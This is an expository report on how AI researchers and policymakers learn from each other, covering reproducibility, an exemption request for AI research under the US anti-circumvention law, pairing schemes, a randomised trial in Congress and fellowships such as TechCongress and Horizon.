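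A clearly explained finding can still be wrong. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that AI research gives policymakers too much noise because researchers publish quickly and seldom check whether others can get the same results. Annual publications in information and computer science grew by 72% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 26% in biomedical and clinical research. The paper recommends that researchers register their predictions before running an experiment, use larger samples and publish negative results.

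Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams take their main example of harm to policy from economics. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries with high public debt grew much more slowly, and governments cited the finding to support spending cuts. Other economists later found missing data and calculation errors. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams do not describe an AI policy that went wrong in this way. To gauge AI research practice, they count papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, that mention the code-sharing site GitHub. The count roughly indicates how many authors share code, but not how many results hold up.

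The warning is still plausible, and it is a good reason for officials to ask whether another team has reached the same finding with different data or methods. A technical mentor can often answer this in minutes, while the official might need days.

### Asking for what nobody can deliver

In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT because it objected to how OpenAI had collected and used personal data to train the model. OpenAI added disclosures, and the authority let the service return. Sun and colleagues point out that the restrictions applied to the service, although the personal data may already have become part of the model. Engineers can delete a person's record from a database, but in 2023 they had no dependable way to remove one person's data from a trained model without training it again. The disclosures told people what OpenAI was doing but did not remove any personal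 data already in the model.

Smaller institutions make similar demands. *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (2025) finds that many organisations' policies require people to declare when they have used AI, even though no robust method exists to detect it. Rules can also be technically possible but fail to achieve their aim. For example, the first US limits on AI chip exports still allowed Nvidia to sell slightly altered chips to China.

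Researchers sometimes ask an office for something it has no power to grant. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. In the 2024 round, AI researchers wanted an exemption for "trustworthiness" research, which looks for problems such as bias. The Hacking Policy Council (HPC), a group that works on the law around security research, supported them. In a joint letter, HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) warned that the lack of legal protection was likely to discourage such work.

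The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she accepted that the trustworthiness of AI was important but thought the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their own platforms. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better able to help. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes another official, who said the request "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

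The request had some merit. NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency that the Copyright Office has to consult, supported enabling the research. In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy also welcomes the final rule's clarification that the research techniques do not violate section 1201. But an exemption from copyright law would not have stopped an AI company from closing a researcher's account.

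A technical mentor could have asked the Italian authority how anyone would check that the remedy had affected the model, and a policy mentor could have asked the researchers which law was stopping them and who could change it. Researchers often leave such questions unanswered. *The Policy Deficit in AI x Social-Emotional Learning Research* (2026) reviewed 65 studies and found that only about a quarter made policy recommendations. It urges authors to specify who should do what, when, and where.

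### Neither side knows what to ask

Mentors can answer only the questions people think to ask. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2026), Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers between March and August 2025 about projects that apply AI to social problems. One researcher said partner organisations "don't know what to ask for" because they don't know what AI can do. The researchers knew too little about the partners' work to suggest better questions.

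Misunderstandings can waste months. One team spent about half a year working out what data its partner had before learning that the partner had never collected the data the project needed. In a wildlife project, a senior official liked the idea of using AI against poachers, but the rangers said they needed better shoes and guns. A researcher who had met only the official would have thought the partner wanted AI.

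Most of the partners were non-profits and hospitals, and the interviews give only the researchers' side. But government work seems to have similar gaps. For *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), an AI expert interviewed policymakers about a published model for matching homeless people with services and found that the model differed from the way matching really worked. Researchers also know little about what officials most need to learn. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which surveyed officials in 2022 and 2023, calls for research into where policymakers feel least prepared.

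Majumdar and colleagues' interviewees most often recommended an early "quick win", such as a simple data analysis that answers a question the partner already has. This builds trust and lets the researcher learn how the organisation works before anyone commits to a complicated model. A "champion" inside the organisation also helps, especially one with some training in economics or probability who can explain the project to colleagues.

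Other teams relied on intermediaries, such as social work or public health scholars who already knew the partner well. This can save years of introductions, but it can also shut out newcomers who don't know the right intermediary.

A mentoring pair may learn more from watching each other work than from a long list of prepared questions. The official can walk the researcher through a recent decision, including what data was missing and who could have blocked it. The researcher can run a small test of a model on a real task and let the official see where it fails.

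### When the disagreement is real

All these remedies assume that both sides want to be understood. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that people in AI often benefit from ambiguity. A company can say that its model "reasons", let investors and officials imagine human thought, and retreat to a narrow technical meaning when someone objects. The paper calls this "glosslighting".

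LaCroix and colleagues give the example of an influential paper on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The researchers left open whether the model was actually reasoning, yet their title declared that the method "Elicits Reasoning". LaCroix and colleagues do not claim that such speakers always mean to mislead. For their theory to apply, the ambiguity only has to work predictably in the speakers' favour. This makes the theory hard to test, because a researcher who is honestly confused and one who is deliberately overselling can write the same sentence.

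Self-interest is easier to see in disputes over legal definitions. Clearview AI built a facial recognition system trained on up to three billion images. When regulators objected on privacy grounds, the company replied that its algorithm was separate from its database and therefore neutral. Clearview had an obvious interest in having regulators judge the model separately from the rest of the system. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that where the company could keep operating depended mainly on differences in privacy law, so a clearer definition might have changed little. The New York agency that worried about spreadsheets may also have wanted to avoid the new oversight, if it would have been subject to it.

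What officials learn can also depend on who teaches them. *Regulating AI* reports that 19 of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's AI committee came from industry, while three came from civic groups. Reports from the 18 states in the study discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks. The study does not show that industry's presence caused this, but a committee that learns about AI mostly from industry has reason to consult more people outside it.

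Researchers have their own interests too, and better explanations won't change how universities promote them. Majumdar and colleagues' interviewees said that universities reward frequent publication, while useful projects can need months of engineering that leads to no paper. One interviewee said partners suspect that researchers "just come and get a paper, and then you're gone".

The mix of causes varies. Not knowing what to ask seems to come mostly from a lack of knowledge, whereas the rangers' request for shoes was a dispute about how to spend money. A mentoring pair can often tell which kind of problem they have by agreeing on terms and facts first, then seeing whether they still disagree. If they do, as Hooker and Wiener probably would have over the California threshold, a mentor can still explain the other side's reasons fairly and disclose any stake in the outcome.

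## Does matching researchers with policymakers change what either side does?

The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, has run a scheme pairing scientists with policymakers since 2001, in partnership with the government's science and engineering network. In March 2026, 31 scientists spent a week in Westminster with parliamentarians and civil servants, with return visits planned for later in the year (Royal Society, 2026).

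Participants usually speak well of these schemes, but it is harder to find out whether anyone works differently afterwards. A randomised trial in the US Congress suggests that matching can change how offices write bills. A large evaluation in England found that people gained skills and contacts, but it found no evidence of an effect on policy.

### A week in Westminster

Khutoryanskiy (2026), a pharmaceutical scientist at the University of Reading, reported that more than 300 people applied for about 30 places. He heard talks from the organisations that bring science into government, shadowed the MP Yuan Yang at a meeting of a parliamentary magazine's advisory board, and watched Prime Minister's Questions. He also found a parliamentary briefing on his own subject, alternatives to animal experiments, and would gladly have contributed to it if he had known about it. He has since signed up for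 the newsletter that advertises such chances to contribute.

The week includes some practice at giving advice. In an exercise described in the Government Science and Engineering Profession's *Bringing Science and Policy Together* (2026), participants played officials writing a short submission to a minister about whether emerging technologies could prevent whale strandings by 2035. They had limited time to consider feasibility, alternatives, other departments and the press. A policymaker from the environment department said afterwards that they were more inclined to work with academics, having learned "how much they want to engage with us".

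The scheme covers every science, and AI is now one of its subjects. In *Trading places in parliament*, Collomosse (2025) describes his week with the AI and disinformation team at the UK's science and technology department. He was a close match because he leads a research centre that works on fake media. He also helped set up an industry initiative on the authenticity of online content, according to DECaDE's *Trading places* (2025). Some matches are looser. Loughborough University (2025) reported that Matthew Inglis, who studies mathematical thinking, shadowed Lord Clement-Jones, a party spokesperson on the digital economy.

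The return visit gives the policymaker a chance to teach as well as learn. Swann's *Four days inside Government* gives the fullest account. Swann, a children's doctor and researcher at the University of Edinburgh, was paired with Ester Pink, a senior policy adviser at the energy department. In Westminster, after a long explanation, someone asked Swann, "can you make it into three bullet points?" Pink then spent three days in Edinburgh, where she coached the researchers as she would brief a minister, with lines to take, answers to use if pressed, and subjects to avoid. She was especially interested in how the group involves patients in its research and whether the same methods could improve government consultations. This is close to mutual mentoring, though the account of what Pink learned comes from Swann.

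The European Parliament runs a lighter scheme. Its Panel for the Future of Science and Technology has matched researchers with members of the Parliament for nearly a decade, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Pairing scheme*. In 2025 the panel arranged for its members to meet scientists with grants from the European Research Council. Members of a science panel presumably already care about science, so the meetings may do less for colleagues who don't. The British scheme also takes civil servants, who often do the detailed work on a policy.

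### The political tourist

Smith (2012), in *The scientist as political tourist*, argued that a week in Westminster "smacks of political tourism". At 19 he had spent five days in an Australian MP's constituency office, which led to three years of part-time paid work there. The job taught him far more about politics than the week had. He also thought that pairing exaggerates the distance between the two professions, a criticism also made of the two-communities theory, and that it treats Parliament as the place for politics and the laboratory as the place for science.

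But Smith's own five days led to the job, and he accepted that a short visit could be a good start. The MP Jim Cousins wrote in *Making an Impact* that the scheme "can also bear directly on practical issues", and gave his 2004 pairing with the scientist Hayley Fowler as an example. Khutoryanskiy's discovery of the briefings was also practical and took only a few days.

One of Smith's readers complained instead that politicians need to understand risk, probability and statistics more urgently than they need to see how research happens. This objection is fairly strong for AI, where most of the work happens on a screen and a lab tour shows very little. An official would probably learn more from an hour watching a researcher test a model and argue about the result.

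Smith wanted to know how many pairs kept talking, but the Royal Society's *Past Pairing Scheme cohorts* is not enough to tell. It links to 15 articles and posts about the 2026 cohort, mostly by participants or their employers, and people who found the week pointless are unlikely to write about it.

### An experiment in Congress

A better test took place in the 116th US Congress, which began in January 2019. Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, ran a randomised trial of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme that connects congressional offices with researchers on child and family policy. Its staff act as intermediaries and follow seven steps:

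1. They ask each office about its policy goals for the session.
2. They recruit researchers with relevant expertise into a "rapid response network" and record what each one knows.
3. They train the researchers in how Congress works and what counts as lobbying.
4. They go back to the offices to find out what each one needs soon.
5. They bring legislative staff and researchers together to discuss the evidence.
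6. Straight after the meeting, they agree on the next tasks, a timetable and who will follow up.
7. The researchers go on answering requests, for example with briefs, testimony or comments on a draft bill.

The trial included 96 offices and 226 researchers, and the team randomised the two groups separately. Control offices received publicly available research materials, and control researchers received a standard training course on working with policymakers. Unusually for this field, the team studied both groups, so the trial can show whether either side changed.

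Staff and researchers answered surveys at the start and again about six months later. The team also read the offices' bills. In the six months after the programme began, the offices introduced 2,029 pieces of legislation. Of these, 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of those 405 contained language about research.

| Outcome for congressional offices | Programme compared with control | Uncertainty |
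|---|---|---|
| Value placed on research for understanding an issue | 7% higher | p = 0.04 |
| Value placed on research for directly shaping policy | No clear difference | p = 0.77 |
| Value placed on research for defending or attacking a proposal | No clear difference | p = 0.36 |
| Offices introducing a child and family bill with research language | 23.3% more | Statistically significant; no interval in the main text |
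| Offices introducing a child and family bill without it | 20.8% fewer | No interval in the main text |
| Offices introducing any child and family bill | No clear difference | No interval in the main text |

The paper's 23% figure is based on the number of offices that introduced at least one bill referencing research, but people often misquote it. Even one of the trial's researchers wrote, in Penn State's *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence*, that supported legislators introduced 23% more such bills.

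The 23% increase amounts to only somewhere between 6 and 11 offices. Overall, 65% of offices introduced a bill with research language. If the supported and control groups were equal in size, a 23% relative increase means that about 72% of supported offices did so, compared with 58% of controls. If the increase is 23 percentage points, the rates are about 77% and 54%.

The effect still looks real, because the two groups had not differed in the six months before the trial and the people who coded the bills did not know which group an office belonged to.

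The 7% result is weaker. Its p-value of 0.04 means that a difference at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time if the programme did nothing, but the trial's registration, copied on the website Syfrah (2018), lists 12 primary outcomes. If the programme had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one passing the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The paper's main text covers only some of the 12. For example, it leaves out research use in legislators' official statements, which the team had planned to study, according to a proposal published by its funder, the William T. Grant Foundation (2023).

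Researchers in the programme learned more about lobbying rules and came to believe more strongly that policy work improved their own research. Their contact with policymakers stayed at about the same level while the control group's fell, so the programme seems to have prevented a decline. Crowley and colleagues connect the decline to the politics of the time, when many researchers felt that science was under attack.

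### What research language in a bill can show

A bill counted as using research if it referred to scientific evidence, called for a study or reported statistical results, among other signs. These signs can show that someone in the office thought about research, but not whether the research was good or changed what the bill would do. An AI bill with a poor compute threshold would count if it also required an agency to study the matter.

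The share of bills that pass such a test also depends on how people count. About 27% of the trial's child and family bills had research language. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, by the trial's leaders in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the share of bills with evidence language at 70% in 2017. The counts cover different bills and probably use different lists of terms. *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers' use of research evidence*, by Long, Green and colleagues from the same team, describes such measures as still in early development.

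The leaders' article adds that federal bills on behavioural health were more than three times as likely to become law if they explicitly cited scientific evidence. The citations may not explain the difference, since sponsors with experienced staff and a committee's backing probably write more careful bills and also get more of them passed.

An office can also look for research that supports what it already wants. The Journalist's Resource describes an analysis of 25 years of US policy documents, which found very little overlap between the studies that Democratic and Republican committees cite. This holds even when both parties write about the same topic, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan cited science is rarely used by policymakers*. In the trial, supported offices did not place clearly more value on using research to back positions they already held.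 That is somewhat reassuring, though staff may not admit to valuing research for this purpose in a survey.

### What happened in the meetings

Guillot-Wright and Oliver (2022), in *Improving the influence of evidence in policy creation*, studied the same trial by interviewing 17 policymakers, 23 researchers and 5 programme staff. One of them also moved to the Washington area and sat in on 24 meetings between researchers and legislative staff. Both co-wrote the trial paper, but neither helped design or run the programme.

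Most people enjoyed taking part. Researchers said the meetings helped them understand how policy is made, and they were pleasantly surprised by how much the staffers knew. But most of the contacts were short and tied to a single meeting, and Guillot-Wright and Oliver found no evidence of long-term relationships between researchers and staffers. They also found no change in staffers' attitudes to evidence, which is another reason to treat the 7% survey result with caution.

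The contacts were short partly because the intermediaries did their job well. They introduced everyone, reminded staffers what they had asked for and steered the conversation when it wandered, which calmed nervous researchers. But staffers who wanted something later wrote to the programme rather than to the researchers, and the programme's staff passed the researchers' material on. One researcher wondered whether the work "just sort of disappears into the ether of the Hill".

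Other problems were easier to fix. Both sides complained that there were too many people in the room. Some staffers could not tell how the programme differed from the Congressional Research Service. The training began as six live sessions and was later cut to five recorded videos and a preparation meeting, but most researchers did not watch the videos. Researchers found the preparation meeting most useful, so an AI scheme with little time for training should probably use it for that meeting.

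One reliable contact may be more useful than thirty professors to an office that needs an answer within days. But a staffer who only receives documents from an intermediary is getting a service, and has little chance to teach the researcher anything.

### The English programme

Five English universities ran the Capabilities in Academic Policy Engagement (CAPE) programme with the Government Office for Science, Parliament's science office and the innovation agency Nesta. It offered fellowships in both directions, small grants for joint projects, training, and events that included a pairing scheme.

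*The Capabilities in Academic Policy Engagement (CAPE) programme in England* (Mäkelä, Boaz and Oliver, 2025) reports an evaluation of the programme carried out between 2021 and 2024. The evaluators interviewed 129 people, observed 32 events and received 42 survey responses, a response rate of 27%. Of the 42 respondents, 29 reported changes in skills, 27 reported changes in relationships or trust, and 17 reported informing the content or direction of a decision or policy. In interviews, however, people mostly described effects they hoped for and could not point to specific cases. The evaluators concluded that they had no evidence of an impact on policy processes or outcomes.

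The form of contact mattered. One official on a fellowship compared a series of meetings with academics to "speed-dating". The meetings produced plenty of ideas but left no time to think a problem through. Another enjoyed the same kind of conversations and was surprised to end up discussing the philosopher Michel Foucault. The small grants for joint projects were the most consistently popular part of the programme, since they gave people who often already knew each other something to work on together. Academics who worked inside government departments valued learning how officials reach decisions, which is hard to learn from documents.

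Much of the benefit went to people who needed it least, since 86% of survey respondents had done this kind of work before CAPE. Organisers in a hurry chose academics they had seen perform well, and grant panels tended to favour applications with links to other parts of the programme. Mäkelä and colleagues warn that this can entrench inequalities. In AI, the same few well-known researchers could end up briefing every committee.

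### Why both studies can be right

The American trial found an effect and the English evaluation did not, but they measured different outcomes. The trial checked whether congressional offices put sentences about research into bills within six months, which an office can decide to do by itself. The English evaluation concerned changes in national policy, which need ministers, money and often several departments. A conversation with an academic could also influence an official's advice without leaving a trace that an evaluator could find.

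The trial also had a control group, so it could detect a modest difference between offices. CAPE had no control group, and its evaluators note that its design could not show which activities produce which effects. CAPE may therefore have influenced policy in ways they could not see.

The programmes also differed. The American staff asked offices what they were working on and then found researchers to match. CAPE mostly responded to opportunities as they came up, and its fellowships and grants took too long to set up to help with urgent questions. A scheme that starts from a bill already in progress is more likely to affect it.

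The two accounts differ less about relationships than they first seem to. Guillot-Wright and Oliver saw brief meetings lead to useful exchanges of information but no lasting ties. In CAPE, trust grew mainly where people met repeatedly or worked on a joint project.

### Hardly anyone checks

Both studies are exceptions, because organisations in this field seldom measure their results. Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *What works to promote research-policy engagement?*, searched for organisations that try to connect research with policy, mainly in the UK. They found 513, running 1,923 activities, with rapid growth since 2010. Only about 6% of the activities had a public evaluation (141 of 2,321, a total that counts some activities under more than one heading).

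Many of the evaluations were end-of-project summaries, often written by people who had worked on the project. The review found no robust evaluation that convincingly showed an effect on decision-makers' use of evidence. Its search for organisations ended in December 2020, before Crowley and colleagues published their results, so their trial adds to this record rather than contradicting it.

The evaluations of partnerships that did exist tended to show that researchers benefited more than their partners, unless the partnership was well managed. Oliver and colleagues also think that badly run schemes do harm. Policymakers have limited time, and one who has wasted an afternoon with an academic may refuse to see the next.

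A small group of people produced much of this evidence. Kathryn Oliver is an author of the trial paper, the ethnography, the CAPE evaluation and the review. The sceptical findings are therefore less independent of each other than they look, although she also reported the positive result.

### How far the trial carries over to AI

The trial tested one programme, on child and family policy, in one Congress. Crowley and colleagues hope that others will copy the programme in different fields, but warn that this may not be feasible without earlier work to build relationships. They repeated it on a smaller scale with about 20 state legislators in Texas. *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy* (Hoelscher, van den Berg and colleagues, 2024) describes how a Texas team adapted it to public health. Crowley's team also ran a separate trial of sending research to state legislators (Scott,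 Collier and colleagues, 2023, *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*). The subjects of these studies are much closer to child welfare than to machine learning.

The basic procedure is to ask an office what it is drafting, find someone who knows the subject and arrange a meeting that week. This should work for AI, and it would have helped with the confusions over compute in California. Researchers would need the same lesson on lobbying rules.

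The needs assessment would be harder for AI policy. A staffer who works on child maltreatment can usually describe the problem and say what evidence would help, but one newly assigned to an AI bill may not know what to ask. An intermediary without technical training could then write down the wrong request without noticing. The program would probably need a technical researcher at the first meeting, which would make it more expensive.

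Even the pilot, which served ten congressional offices, took a lot of researchers' time. Scott and colleagues estimate that around 30 researchers volunteered roughly 288 hours to answer requests. AI researchers may be willing to volunteer too, but training them not to lobby would not remove company researchers' stake in a bill. The intermediary would have to disclose that stake and offer the office a second expert who has none. Factsheets on AI would also need rewriting more often than those on preventing child abuse.

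It is reasonable to expect matching to keep AI researchers involved and lead some offices to write more about evidence in their bills. There is much less reason to expect better AI laws, because neither study showed better laws in any field. Year-long placements in an office allow more contact, but for far fewer people.

In an AI trial, organisers could randomly choose which of the offices that ask for help receive it, and then measure more than wording. They could test whether staff can distinguish a total number of operations from a number of operations per second, or a model from a system. Independent experts could judge whether the definitions in the offices' bills would work, without knowing which offices had received help. To measure what the researchers learned, organisers could ask them which agency has the power to act on their advice.

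## What do technical advisers do and learn inside a policymaker's office?

A technologist who works in a congressional office for a year has time to learn things they would miss in a week's visit. The nonprofit TechCongress has arranged such placements since 2016. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) traces the program to its founder Travis Moore's time working for Representative Henry Waxman. When Moore had to draft Waxman's position on a cybersecurity bill, nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, so he went to a big technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable".

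Khan reports in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that TechCongress had placed nearly 140 people by mid-2026. The best evidence on what they and their colleagues teach each other is still a set of 17 interviews from 2018. Since then, journalists have written more about who pays such advisers than about their work.

### Getting into an office

TechCongress wants people who understand technology and can explain it, and it does not expect them to have worked in government. Early-career fellows have two to six years of experience, and senior fellows have at least eight. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* describes the selection process. Applicants send two essays, a policy memo and a CV with their name removed. Reviewers read these without seeing applicants' names, then hold interviews of 20 and 45 minutes and check references. In 2027, early-career fellows will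 serve from January to October, and senior fellows will stay until December. Early-career fellows will receive a stipend of $6,500 a month, according to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*.

Applicants with a single cause are unlikely to get into TechCongress. Moore told Bordelon that it is "a red flag" when someone wants to work only on AI. But the program has become more flexible about who counts as a technologist. Khan, who manages recruitment, writes that in its early years it looked for degrees or experience in science or engineering. It has since taken journalists, geneticists and economists.

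The year starts with three weeks of orientation. In January 2026 the fellows mapped the organisations that deal with Congress and learned which committee controls which subject, how to plan a hearing and how to write a memo. Former fellows took them through two real efforts on algorithmic accountability and a national privacy law, as TechCongress reported. Fellows then spend several weeks interviewing with offices. TechCongress makes introductions, but the fellow and the office choose each other.

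A fellow reports to a senior staffer and does much the same work as other staff, such as reading bills, meeting visitors and drafting letters. TechCongress tells applicants that fellows rarely get a law passed in their year. It judges fellows' success mostly by what they learn, and by that standard the fellowship is more like mentoring than consulting.

### The 2018 interviews

*TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018) is the fullest public account of what technologists and congressional staff learn from each other. Shorr interviewed ten of the first fellows and seven of the senior staff who supervised them (four Democrats and three Republicans).

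The account is also friendly. Moore helped set the questions. Shorr writes that the project did not focus on "probing for weakness in the way that a typical evaluation would", and he put his suggestions for running the organisation in a separate, confidential report. Five of the ten fellows were only about three months into their fellowships. The interviews can show what people thought they had learned, but not whether any policy improved.

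Most fellows used Congress's quicker tools. Seven of the ten used letters from members to agencies or companies, six helped to staff hearings, and five took part in office meetings. Only two worked on bills, which take longer and demand more skill. The fellows disagreed about the letters. One said they "shame the recipients into doing what you want them to do", while another thought that an office that really cared should legislate.

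Some advisers influenced bills without writing their own. One fellow drafted amendments to bills that already had a good chance of passing. Another phoned offices whose technology plans seemed misguided and sometimes persuaded them to change those plans.

### What the fellows learned

New fellows mainly had to learn which ideas were practical. A supervisor advised them to do this in the first month, because a fellow who takes a long time to adapt has less time left for policy. Nobody taught it formally. One fellow said that 95% of the learning came from turning up and seeing how the office worked. At first he probably made more work than he saved, because colleagues had to fix what he did.

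Julie Lin, a Microsoft hardware engineer who became a fellow in 2022, had a similar experience. She told TechCongress that staff passed on what they knew by word of mouth and wrote little of it down. She also missed being able to measure her progress, as she had in engineering, and struggled to tell whether her policy work was having any effect.

Another of Shorr's fellows arrived with a low opinion of government, saw no point in conversations, and thought officials were only pretending to work. After spending whole days in conversations, the fellow saw that staff were comparing competing views before advising a powerful decision-maker. The science funding committees that Collins watched worked in much the same way.

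Fellows often lacked what one supervisor called "a political filter". Staff ask whether a proposal would improve policy, but also whether anyone would notice it and whether constituents could understand it. An AI researcher who cares most about testing advanced models might need this filter to understand why a senator would rather start with children's use of chatbots.

Fellows also learned how the parties usually behave. Democrats tended to be tougher on companies, and Republicans on government agencies. One fellow warned that anyone who went further than their party usually did should expect pushback. Supervisors disagreed about how much to involve fellows in politics. One kept them away from politically charged subjects, while another thought they had better political instincts than people assumed.

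### What the offices learned

Fellows were especially useful when companies visited. Shorr calls them "polite-but-firm bullshit detectors", and some committee offices had visitors almost constantly. Someone who has built similar products can tell when a visitor is exaggerating what is technically possible. A fellow meeting an AI company, for example, might think to ask whether its safety tests covered the version now on sale or an earlier one. Colleagues in the room can learn to ask the same question next time.

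Fellows also alerted their offices to problems worth taking up. In the first month, one fellow noticed that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. A senior staffer said the most successful fellows push their offices somewhat, because they can see openings for policy on subjects unfamiliar to everyone else there.

While Shorr was doing his interviews, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress. A fellow who had helped one member prepare for the hearing blamed the weak questioning on Congress's lack of technical staff, and thought their own office had done much better than most. That is plausible, though a fellow has an obvious reason to believe it.

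It is less clear that the offices learned anything that outlasted the fellowship. One supervisor said a fellow "just made us so much faster", and another compared the change to moving from regular to high-definition television. Both were praising the help they received, and an office with a fellow to question its visitors has less need to learn how to question them itself. Shorr's list of questions for supervisors included whether the experience had changed their approach to technology, but his report includes little of what they answered. Two offices, those of Senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz, kept the expertise by hiring their fellows, and both are hosting fellows again in 2026.

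### Activists and specialists

One fellow, who had more policy experience than most of the others, doubted that engineering had much to do with success and credited being "an activist more than a technologist". The fellow argued that an office can use only a small part of what an engineer knows, and that even this is useless without the ability to think strategically and break a problem into manageable pieces. But the fellow accepted that too few technologists have a background in advocacy to fill a programme. Shorr recommends including one or two people with policy experience in each class, since they can mentor the rest.

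Another fellow worried about "overconfidence in a domain area I actually don't have expertise in". He had been at cross-purposes with two other fellows over an issue in his own specialty, which made him more cautious about subjects he knew less well.

Offices can easily encourage that overconfidence. Three fellows each told Shorr that "Tech touches everything", and two other fellows and six of the seven supervisors said something similar. A supervisor who believes this may bring every technical question to one person, whether or not that person knows the answer.

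### The 2026 fellows

TechCongress gives figures of both 16 and 15 fellows for January 2026 because 16 started orientation and 15 took up posts. Its *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists the sixteenth without an office. The organisation had aimed to recruit 20, after placing 14 in 2025.

According to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, eight of the 15 fellows work for Democrats and six for Republicans. The other is helping the House Appropriations Committee modernise its procedures. Nine have AI explicitly in their portfolios.

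| Office | AI-related work | Fellow's background |
|---|---|---|
| House Judiciary Committee, Democratic staff | AI ethics, intellectual property, competition and surveillance | Led responsible AI at GitHub |
| House Oversight Committee, Democratic staff | Federal government technology, including AI | Software engineer at Google |
| House Select Committee on China, Republican staff | AI, chips and robotics | Weapons analyst and former Army officer |
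| Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | AI regulation, data centres and automation | Biotech co-founder and state policy adviser |
| Rep. Julie Fedorchak (Republican) | Energy for AI, including data centres | Technology consultant |
| Sen. Brian Schatz (Democrat) | AI governance | Led teen content safety for the Facebook app |
| Sen. Mark Warner (Democrat) | AI and jobs, and AI tools for staff | User experience researcher |
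| Sen. Mike Rounds (Republican) | AI, data and workforce policy | Marine veteran with experience in AI strategy |
| Sen. Eric Schmitt (Republican) | AI for national security | Supported the Coast Guard's first computer vision model |

A tenth fellow, an engineer who has built news analysis tools with language models, works on chip export controls for the Republican staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

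Judging by their biographies, few of these fellows have trained or tested advanced AI models professionally. Their experience is mostly in software, security, data or product management, which suits an office that handles subjects as different as data centres and online safety. But on a question such as how to set a compute threshold, a fellow may help most by knowing which researcher to call.

### Specialists from Horizon and AAAS

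The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits the specialists that TechCongress avoids. It places experts in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. They stay for up to two years, according to *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a recruitment notice. The extra time could matter a lot, since Shorr's interviewees described fellows "hitting stride" after a year, when most had to leave.

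The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in government for about 50 years, and in 2023 it had more than 270 in Congress and federal agencies. That July, the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie urged the AAAS chief executive to send AI experts to Congress without waiting for the following year's class. By October, six AI fellows were working in the Senate. Five had PhDs and two had worked for big technology firms.

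This was fast enough to help with the AI bills senators were then considering, which an annual scheme might have missed. But about 35% of the money came from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, according to Bordelon, and these companies had a stake in those bills. Foundations, nonprofits and individual donors gave the rest, including $150,000 from Horizon.

Specialists may also find it harder to become generalists. One of Shorr's supervisors thought that fellows from AAAS's older programme had trouble getting beyond their research specialty and knew less about how government works. That is one person's opinion, and it predates AAAS's AI programme.

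### Do the funders gain influence?

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Horizon fellows were working for three senators who led on AI legislation. Horizon's first funder was Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. It also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

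Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funders have policy interests. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Open Philanthropy's focus on human extinction would distract Congress from bias and misinformation. She also thought Senator Richard Blumenthal's proposed licences for advanced AI would protect the companies already in the lead. Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

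Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson argued that rules for the most powerful models would cost the biggest companies most. In general, the senators' offices that answered said the senators made their own decisions.

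The articles do not trace any line of a bill to a funder's wishes. Politico found many of the placements on Horizon's own website, so "covertly", Fortune's (2023) word for Open Philanthropy's influence, does not seem quite right. The charge that the scheme served AI companies is hard to settle because people disagreed about whom licensing would help. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, for example, had publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

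The worry about which subjects get attention has better support. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Even so, if a funder with this interest pays for many of the AI specialists in Congress, staff will probably hear more about catastrophic risks, however honest each fellow is. Whether this extra attention is a distortion or a correction depends on how serious those risks are.

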